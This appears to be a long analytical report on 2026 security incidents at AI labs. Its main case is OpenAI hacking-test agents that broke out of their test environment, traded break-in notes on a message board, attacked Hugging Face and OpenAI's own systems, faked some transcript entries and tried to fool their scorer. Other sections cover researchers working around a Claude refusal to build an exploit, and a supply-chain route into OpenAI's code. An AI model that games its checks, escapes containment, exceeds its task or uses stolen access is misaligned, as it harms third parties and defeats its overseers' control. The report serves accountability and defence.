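The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the hardest to defend. The responders knew by then that agents in a hacking test had found a way to communicate and were moving through OpenAI's network. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the test could go on. Perhaps the activity seemed normal to them because the agents were supposed to be hacking. They would probably have responded differently to an alert about an outsider doing the same things.

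OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a broken service. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board later that day.

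On 26 May, six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI agents in a different experiment used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials without permission to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there. OpenAI found no evidence linking the two incidents. The May incident might have been a warning for Hugging Face, but OpenAI apparently learned of it only when it investigated in the summer.

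OpenAI had automatic monitors that might have caught all of this by reading the reasoning models write out as they work. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding, but not on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, but even a much weaker monitor might have picked up agents telling one another about their break-ins.

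OpenAI published two slightly different assessments of its response on the same day. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the blog post, OpenAI wrote "should have" and admitted weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings. The blog post is fairer, because responders could already see on 27 June and 5 July that test agents were attacking OpenAI's systems.

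### How the two companies found out

The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The company's automatic detection system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, flagged it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had closed the flaws the intruder used, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model that system used.

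Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face reasonably complained that its investigators had to work around safety filters when the attacking agents had none. OpenAI had turned those agents' filters off. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused, so it isn't known whether OpenAI was one of them. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme of cybersecurity access for trusted defenders.

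On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer. It wanted to know whether the intruder had touched any of OpenAI's data.

An alert went off at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July over unusual activity involving accounts on the package service. By 14:43 agents were reading the 956 secrets. About an hour later they broke out of the service's container onto the underlying machine, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests. The agents therefore did much of their worst damage inside OpenAI in the five and a half hours after the alert. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring had already led responders to the same test in June, though some delay is normal while people work out what an alert means.

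The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in at its own systems, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. That was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Nobody has said whether Hugging Face had recognised the address as OpenAI's when the company first got in touch on 17 July.

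Accounts of the first contact differ. Nolan put it on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which drew on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, listed OpenAI's inquiry as a customer under 16 July. The accounts are consistent if Nolan's date refers to the first contact about OpenAI's own role. Either way, a week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it.

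### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after making the connection. Altman wrote on social media that there had been "a significant security incident" during an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). In 2023, OpenAI had said nothing in public about the forum breach, but it had less choice this time because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, had evidence pointing to OpenAI, and had taken the case to the FBI.

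The first statement also gave OpenAI a little too much credit. After describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report showed that the team had actually discovered the later attack on OpenAI's own servers, and had learned about the break-in by talking to Hugging Face. The first statement also called the test environment "highly isolated" without mentioning that agents had got out of it in May and June.

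More details came slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident and said the company was still investigating. The following week Hugging Face released a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI's own update that day was seven bullet points long, according to Fortune (2026). The Black Hat talk on 5 August revealed the events of May and June, and the technical report followed three weeks later.

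That report is unusually frank for a company notice, and most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from it. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's. It contained no code and did not reproduce the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Because a company can adapt ExploitGym's standard instructions, the ones OpenAI used could show whether anyone had told the agents to stay inside the test environment.

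### What OpenAI told staff and the authorities

OpenAI said that teams from across the company reported regularly to its executives during the response, and that it briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee. It has not published what it told the rest of its staff or when. People outside the response may have learned about the incident from Altman's post.

Almost as little is known about OpenAI's contact with law enforcement. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the comment included no dates or agency names. OpenAI may have called the FBI itself or only answered questions arising from Hugging Face's complaint. Only calling the FBI itself would show that its attitude had changed since 2023.

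California's frontier AI law, the first in the country, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, this requirement did not apply because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Even if the requirement had applied, the report would not have had to be public.

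A broader version of the law would not have protected Hugging Face. If it had covered the agents' takeover of the package service, which responders found on 5 July, the deadline for reporting it would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The exclusion matters more when the victim never notices, because then the lab may be the only one able to report the attack. KQED pointed out that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Within weeks, according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta had said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

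### What the outside investigators could check

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at the company over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including unedited reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

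METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that they wanted the test's solutions, but according to METR they had worked out how to generate these within hours. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had on the first evening.

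Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of those on the board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. This matters for judging OpenAI's conduct because the agents had some idea of where the limits were, so clearer instructions might not have been enough.

METR disclosed the limits of its work. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, rather than the single week that Fortune reported, so it included the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. But the agreed questions excluded OpenAI's response to those warnings, the strength of its safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the figure of 956 secrets. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged to help check its findings, has not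 published its own assessment.

The evidence had weaknesses too. Three people had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. METR caught the model making errors and said it could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though every example METR found was small and easy to spot. Agents had also gained administrator control of the message board's servers before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, but METR thought the agents were unlikely to have deleted or altered many messages.

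OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report beyond the terms of the engagement. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also acknowledged that, while editing, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators. The report's findings about the agents deserve a good deal of trust because they draw on a large and mostly complete set of records, but it offers almost no independent account of the people who were supposed to supervise the agents.

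Shortly before its staff first visited OpenAI, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. An investigator free to choose the questions would presumably have started with the staff on call on 27 June.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut most of the test environment's outside connections. On 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July someone found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. Switching off every known version of these models took nine days, which suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of where they were in use.

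In the larger pause, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for customers. Meanwhile, it tested its defences and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Axios reported that OpenAI had also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model. The company attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the incident and partly to Astra's abilities, so not all of the delay was a response to the July incident.

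Several AI safety experts had told Fortune that OpenAI's own risk policies should have forced it to pause development of the models involved. In their August letter to Altman, attorneys general from 15 states asked the company to end its internal cybersecurity tests. That seems the wrong remedy, because a lab that doesn't measure how well a model can hack will find out from its customers or the people they attack. The states had a much stronger case for pausing the tests until OpenAI showed that its test environment could contain the models, and that pause should have begun on 5 July.

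### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI described the attack as the unintended result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which very persistent agents faced impossible tasks and had access to a message board full of other agents' ideas. It stressed that the agents ran without the protections customers get. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents with the standard customer set-up were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

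The August report casts doubt on the word "unexpected". OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that she had worked at the company on what happens when models get good enough to cheat by breaking through the systems around them. She called the problem really difficult to defend against and said it was one reason she left. She now runs a firm that sells automated hacking tests, so she benefits if companies take the danger seriously. Her account still indicates that someone at OpenAI had foreseen the general problem, if not the message board.

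Schneier thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He asked why nobody had charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got loose. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that if a foreign state had done this deliberately, an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow.

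The comparison works better as a criticism of double standards than as a case for prosecution, because the hacking law mostly punishes intentional access. Robert Morris, whom a jury convicted, meant his program to enter other people's computers but misjudged how fast it would spread, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay where they were. A prosecutor could cite the June and July warnings as signs of recklessness, but it would be hard to argue that OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

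Hugging Face handled its part considerably better than OpenAI did. It detected the attack itself, stopped it within days, told the police and the public while it still had unanswered questions, and then published enough technical evidence for others to learn from. It had responded in much the same way to the Spaces intrusion of 2024. OpenAI had far more warning and took longer to understand what was happening, even though the agents were running on its own machines.

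Hugging Face responded to the intrusion better than it defended against it. Its systems ran code hidden in an uploaded dataset, and one compromised server gave access to several groups of machines. Agents also found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The company promised that serious alerts would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alert about this intrusion had waited over the weekend. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was notably gentle with OpenAI, and thanked it for its collaboration in a statement included in OpenAI's announcement. He also used the occasion to argue for safety work "in the open", the approach his company's business is based on.

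### The official inquiries

The August letter from the 15 attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, also demanded that OpenAI preserve all its records of the incident. Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reported that the state was examining whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's consumer protection laws. Such laws usually don't require proof that a company intended harm, but Alabama will have to explain how a break-in at another business wronged the state's consumers.

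California opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

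An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs over possible dangers to consumers, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had since issued its own subpoena. Delaware's justice department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

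These inquiries can demand records that METR had no right to see, including any notes on why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June and on what the team that spotted the message board in May did with that information.

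## Security researchers reach internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to October 2026

On Saturday 25 July 2026, OpenAI stopped running the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a small security firm, told OpenAI that they could take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who used its help forum, including OpenAI employees. They had broken in with help from Anthropic's model Claude. In October, the start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems.

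Both intrusions were supply-chain attacks. Both teams told the affected lab all or most of what they had done, so outsiders know much more about their methods than about those of the hacker who reached OpenAI's employee forum in 2023.

### From the help forum to the monorepo

Developers ask for help with OpenAI's products on a public forum. The company Discourse hosts the forum and supplies its software, and developers can log in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the team had been studying AI labs for some months and suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could move from it into other OpenAI services. To test this, they first had to break into the forum.

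On 23 July the team noticed that Discourse passed one type of photo to a separate image-reading component, and that the installed version had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the server using a specially made picture. Two days later they uploaded such a picture and gained administrator control of the forum.

A fix for the flaw already existed. Hacktron wrote that the component's maintainers had changed the faulty code in 2025 without marking the change as a security fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked the researchers' account against the official advisories and dated the public notice of the flaw to 19 May 2026. But Discourse built its software on Debian, a free operating system that was still supplying the old version of the component in July. OpenAI could do little about this delay because it did not run the server.

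The access tokens on the forum's server made the break-in serious. With the forum alone, an intruder could have posted under the names of OpenAI's staff, but the company kept its research elsewhere. When Dana, the invented engineer whose password an intruder stole, logs in to the forum, OpenAI's sign-in service issues a token that confirms who she is. That is all the forum requires, so the token should work only there. But OpenAI's tokens also worked on ChatGPT and on Codex, its coding agent, so anyone who controlled the forum could use both services as Dana.

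Without that one permission, the intrusion would have ended at the forum. Hacktron stressed that breaking into any other service that used OpenAI's sign-in would have opened the same route. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, also put more blame on the sign-in design than on Claude, and argued that a competent security programme should have dealt with both weaknesses. This criticism is fair about the tokens but a little harsh about the image flaw, which Debian and Discourse were better placed to fix.

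The researchers needed no more software flaws for the last step. Some OpenAI employees had connected their ChatGPT and Codex accounts to other services so that the AI could work with their code, email or Slack messages. The researchers took over one employee's account and used it to ask Codex to propose a change to OpenAI's monorepo, where Codex already had the employee's permission to work.

According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which Mint also ran as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, the researchers were surprised that the tokens were valid on ChatGPT. But their own account suggests they had half expected it, since they had set out to find roughly this route.

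### The proof and what the researchers read

Hacktron's timeline for 25 July shows that the team had already reported the problem when it entered the employee's account.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:00 to 06:00 | Hacktron took control of the forum |
| 08:00 to 10:00 | It reported to OpenAI that a takeover of the forum could spread to ChatGPT and Codex |
| 13:30 to 15:30 | It took over an employee's account, proposed a change in the monorepo, alerted friends at OpenAI and stopped testing |
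| 22:49 | OpenAI confirmed a fix, about 14 hours after the first report |

The proposed change would have edited a documentation file to add the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (PoC means "proof of concept") and a link to two of the researchers' X accounts. OpenAI did not accept it. The proposal was number 1,186,742, which gives a rough idea of how much work passes through the monorepo.

Hacktron says it demonstrated its access without opening any internal code. OpenAI reviewed its GitHub records and told the Journal that it had found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. Metadata includes file names and dates, and Codex probably needed some of it to prepare the proposal. OpenAI did not specify whether the code changes were the researchers' own proposal or other people's work. The two accounts probably differ over very little code.

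A less restrained intruder could have taken much more. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its model weights. The researchers could read its files by asking ChatGPT, so a thief could have asked for the most valuable methods in plain English. OpenAI confirmed the fix nearly 18 hours after Hacktron entered the forum. Hacktron had sent OpenAI a report in the fourth or fifth hour, but a thief would not have done so and might have kept access for longer.

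There is no sign that OpenAI noticed anything before it received the report. Hacktron had been testing the same image flaw on many companies and knew of only one, Shopify, that had detected its activity.

The flaw also put customers at risk. Pedhapati told CBS News in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the team could have read anything users had discussed with ChatGPT, as well as apps they had connected to it. OpenAI could not argue, as it could in 2023, that only its own secrets were affected. It told the Journal that it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. These changes protected users from then on, but OpenAI did not say in its statement how long the tokens had worked on ChatGPT or whether it had looked for earlier intruders.

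The intrusion became public in mid-September, nearly eight weeks after OpenAI fixed its side. Some delay was sensible because other websites used the same image component, and Debian did not release one of its fixes until 8 August. Discourse had acted quickly, though accounts of the date differ. It told the Journal that it fixed the problem on 25 July, the day it received the report, while Hacktron wrote that a fix was ready the following Monday. The first date may refer to the forums Discourse hosts and the second to the software other people install.

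### The $6,500 bounty

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September, according to The Hacker News (2026). In a comment that Hacktron published, OpenAI said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing on the forum and that the award recognised "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

The exclusion was reasonable because OpenAI can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on Discourse's. It also left a gap in the programme, because a researcher who followed the rules could have found the token problem, for example by logging in to the forum and testing a token from their own account, but could not have broken into the server to show what a criminal would do with it.

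Hacktron's decision to enter an employee's account is harder to judge. OpenAI had received the first report at least three and a half hours earlier, and the employee had not agreed to let strangers into an account that might contain private conversations. But only an employee's account could show that the route led to the monorepo, the most important fact for OpenAI to know. The researchers could have asked OpenAI to check with a volunteer's account. They did at least stop after one harmless proposal.

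Even allowing for the broken rule, the payment looks low. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme in April 2023, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for each finding (OpenAI, 2023). In March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000 (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025; ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, 2025). Hacktron got 6.5 per cent of that maximum for a flaw that led from a public forum to the monorepo. OpenAI explained why it did not pay for the attack on Discourse, but the flaw it did pay for was more serious.

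CBS News reported that Hacktron's team also hoped taking part would help OpenAI and give them access to one of the company's more capable cybersecurity models, which has fewer restrictions. The publicity was presumably also valuable to Hacktron, a young firm that sells security testing.

### What Claude did for Hacktron

The researchers began with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals. It examined the forum software and found that the image component lacked a security fix. On 24 July it produced an attack that worked only with a standard protection switched off. This protection shuffles the locations of data in memory so that an attacker cannot easily predict them. Opus 4.8 failed in several further sessions with the protection on.

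Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. Within three hours the model had a version of the attack working on one of the team's computers, and by the next morning it had adapted the attack to Discourse's setup. Opus 5 refused part of the work, but the researchers found a way around the refusal. They left it running unattended against a forum they had rented from Discourse, and when they checked some hours later, it had broken in. They then used the same program on OpenAI's forum.

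This is fairly good evidence that the newer model made a difference, because the same people gave both models the same problem within about a day. But it's only one problem, and Opus 5 may have benefited from the team's failed attempts with its predecessor. Pedhapati estimated that the work would have taken him two to three months working alone, and that it might take less than a day with the models available in September.

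Infobae's figure of less than $3,000 for AI services covers a two-month project that also targeted Slack, Meta and others, so the amount spent on OpenAI must have been smaller. The count of 72 hours makes the intrusion sound easier than it was, because it begins when the team first examined the forum's image uploads and leaves out the earlier months spent studying how the labs' services fit together. That study gave the researchers the idea of attacking a help forum to reach a company's code, and Hacktron does not credit Claude with the idea.

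Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, reviewed Hacktron's report for the Journal. He argued that the world's software is full of undiscovered flaws because, until last year, only a few thousand people had the skill to find them, and that AI agents now give less skilled people the same ability. Hacktron's work is weak evidence for the second claim, since its researchers were already experts and wrote that skilled guidance remained important. But criminals are trying to get the same tools. The security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that people sell illicit access to specialist accounts like Hacktron's for as little as $800.

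OpenAI's president, Brockman, was more hopeful. He wrote in September that AI would also make it much easier for defenders to find and fix old flaws, and might shift the economics of security in their favour. He may prove right in the long run, but the software's maintainers had already fixed the image flaw, and the defenders' main problem was getting that fix through Debian and Discourse to the forum. AI could speed up that work too, if all the organisations involved use it.

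### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

The Washington Post reported on 26 October that Cathedral had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The newspaper had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, according to UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Cathedral had tested Anthropic's defences under the lab's bug bounty programme and reported its findings in early October.

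The 12 hours do not include several days of failed attempts. By Anthropic's account, reported by Inc. Russia, Cathedral spent those days directly attacking Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' programs. TechRadar reported that human researchers failed for a few days and then used AI agents. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different explanations for the success. If the agents made the difference, Anthropic has to worry about every system that only people have attacked so far, whereas if the change of target did, its own software withstood the attacks and the weakness was in its suppliers' software. Cathedral's case provides less evidence of what AI added than Hacktron's, which included a direct comparison between two models.

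Cathedral withheld the names of the flawed programs, so the exact route is unknown. As an example of the general problem, suppose a lab buys a program for tracking job applicants and lets it read managers' calendars and send messages on Slack. The program stores a credential for each connection so that users don't have to log in every time. An intruder who finds a flaw in the program can use those credentials to read any data they give access to, without attacking Slack or the lab's own software. The tokens on OpenAI's forum were dangerous for much the same reason.

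Through routes like these, the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. It is less clear how much of this material anyone read. Inc. Russia wrote that the agents found paths to it in under 12 hours, while other outlets wrote that the agents accessed it.

The Slack messages may be the most valuable part. Infobae reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had complained about developing such technology "from the Slack of a private company". Messages about advanced models could contain algorithmic secrets, or only meeting times and complaints. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but its statements quoted in the press did not describe the messages.

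### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its source code, its model weights, or customers' conversations with Claude, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. The company switched off the affected programs until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*. It also informed federal officials. Asking suppliers for confirmation was a good precaution because Anthropic could not repair their software itself.

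The company's account of detecting the intrusion is less satisfying. It said it shut off access "the same day", which could mean the day its monitoring first flagged the activity or the day Cathedral's report arrived, and the two might be days apart. The monitoring flagged only "some" of the activity, which implies that it missed the rest. Infobae pointed out that detecting the intrusion did not stop it, since Cathedral still had time to reach the salaries and transcripts.

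Anthropic complained about exaggeration and accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. The accusation matters more in practice, because a company needs a complete list of what a researcher opened to know which credentials to replace and whom to warn. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. That does not really answer the accusation, because a researcher can look at very little and still leave some of it out of the report.

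The accusation suggests that Anthropic's own records include activity missing from Cathedral's report, since Anthropic could hardly know otherwise that the report was incomplete. That supports its claim to have kept a reasonable watch on these systems, at least well enough to reconstruct events afterwards. Anthropic could settle most of this part of the dispute by publishing a timestamped list of the undisclosed actions, without naming the flawed programs. TechRadar could not establish whether Anthropic would pay Cathedral a bounty.

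#### What each side stood to gain

Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral months before it tested Anthropic. The firm has raised $160 million, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. TechRadar mistakenly gave that figure as Anthropic's valuation. Cathedral's directors include the investor Marc Andreessen. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral, according to Inc. Russia, and it was helping the administration model AI-related attacks. A report that a famous lab had been breached in 12 hours could help Cathedral win more federal work.

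Anthropic was preparing for its initial public offering, so a serious breach could have cost it and its investors a lot of money. That gave it a motive to call the affected systems "limited" and to question the conduct of the people who got in. But specific false statements about its security would also have carried a large legal risk so close to the offering. Its denials about code, weights and customer conversations are therefore more credible than its vaguer statements.

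A senior Trump administration official told the Post that the report had circulated among agencies and raised national-security concerns. The official said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. TechRadar disputed that description of Cathedral's founders, since Gavin Kliger, its chief executive, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer. The official was not neutral, because the administration was a Cathedral customer and, as RBC-Ukraine noted, the Pentagon had a long-running dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to develop autonomous weapons.

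The official's main point holds regardless of anyone's motives. Chinese intelligence services have more people and time than Cathedral, and they could look for the same kinds of flaw. But unlike a researcher in a bounty programme, who can set off alarms and still get paid, a spy who wants to keep reading Slack for a year has to avoid them. Anthropic's monitoring might therefore be more useful against a spy than it was against Cathedral, provided somebody responds to the first alert.

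### What outside experts made of the Cathedral case

Alex Stamos independently reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's request. He is the chief information security officer of Cognition, an AI start-up, and formerly ran Stanford University's internet observatory. He considered the discovery significant and called connections to other companies' programs a huge problem for every business. He also thought the report showed a gap in how Anthropic managed its software suppliers, and that the company could have done much better.

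Stamos's view partly supports both sides' accounts. Anthropic can fairly reply that any large company has this problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs was not particularly alarmed by the news, according to TechRadar. But most large companies do not use Slack to discuss technology that a government official, the Post's source, has compared in importance to nuclear weapons. A lab that does so needs to be stricter than other companies about what it connects to Slack.

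Infobae attributed the neglect to economics, arguing that an hour engineers spend protecting sales software is an hour not spent training the next model, and that labs in a race always choose training. This probably explains some neglected programs, but labs do sometimes put security first. OpenAI fixed its token problem within a day of hearing about it. After the summer's incidents, Brockman said, the company put a quarter of its production engineers' projects on hold so that they could work on defence, and they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". Labs will evidently spend the hours after a bad enough scare, though examining the tokens before Hacktron did would have taken less time.

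Infobae also concluded, wrongly, that the Hacktron intrusion failed to get into the well-guarded part of the lab, where the models are. Hacktron started at a help forum and could read OpenAI's main code repository by the afternoon. Infobae concluded the same about the Cathedral intrusion, and that seems right, as far as anyone can tell.

### OpenAI hires both teams

In early November, about a week after the Post's report, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*, Cathedral's researchers will join OpenAI's next security sprint, a period when staff concentrate on finding and fixing flaws. They will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences, then check whether the fixes work. OpenAI explained in TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that older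 methods of protection are no longer enough by themselves.

OpenAI also took on Hacktron. Zhang wrote in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron would focus on connections with third-party services, the kind of weakness that both it and Cathedral had used. Hacktron's researchers also get broader access to OpenAI's most capable models for security work, which Pedhapati's team had wanted from the start.

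OpenAI also raised its bounties, though accounts of the increase vary. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* reported that payments for critical flaws had more than quadrupled and that OpenAI had not given exact figures. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reported that average rewards for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled, and that an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or its developer service could now earn up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses.

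If those figures are right, the basic maximum has not changed since March 2025, and the increase is mostly for findings that earn less, where it will probably do the most good. Few researchers can expect the top prize, but many will compare the usual payment with the weeks of work a report takes. Four times Hacktron's bounty would be $26,000, still about a quarter of the maximum. Higher payments do not solve the problem Hacktron ran into, because OpenAI still cannot authorise outsiders to attack a supplier such as Discourse. A contract with a security firm could help if the supplier signs it too.

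Hiring people who have just broken into a lab is sensible, and security companies have long found customers this way, but it makes those people less independent. Kliger said that OpenAI was "setting an important example", and Zayne Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, said it was "setting a strong example". Neither firm now has much reason to publish an embarrassing account of OpenAI's security, and the public knows about the July intrusion in such detail largely because Hacktron published one.

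The arrangement with Cathedral is also awkward for Anthropic. Within weeks of reaching Anthropic's salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models, Cathedral had agreed to work for OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest competitors. No source suggests that Cathedral kept or shared any of this material, and its contract with OpenAI could forbid it to do so. But the arrangement makes Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed activity more serious, because Anthropic would need a complete list of Cathedral's activity to know what its staff might remember.

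## The recording device in an OpenAI conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a conference room television in one of the company's San Francisco offices. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, which OpenAI also used to brief government officials. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

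Federal prosecutors accuse Alfozan of planting the device. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, he tried to record conversations he had no permission to hear, whereas the convicted Google engineer Linwei Ding mostly copied documents that his job allowed him to read.

### How OpenAI identified a suspect

OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device around 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company called the device "sophisticated". The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* reported that it was a small circuit board with a microphone, sold on Amazon for $24. Both descriptions may be fair, because a hobbyist can program such a board to encrypt what it records.

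OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out what the device was and where it had come from, but it has not explained what the models contributed. The evidence in the criminal complaint includes security camera footage of Alfozan near the room about 12 times in the previous month, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

The complaint also cites a chatbot account associated with his wife, which shared several identifiers with his own account. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using the account asked how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen live and encrypt the memory card, according to the FBI's summary, as relayed in the Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*. Some of the prompts contained the MAC address of the device OpenAI later found. Because a MAC address identifies one piece of hardware on a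 network, this is the most specific link the complaint makes between the account and the device, though prosecutors still have to show who wrote the prompts.

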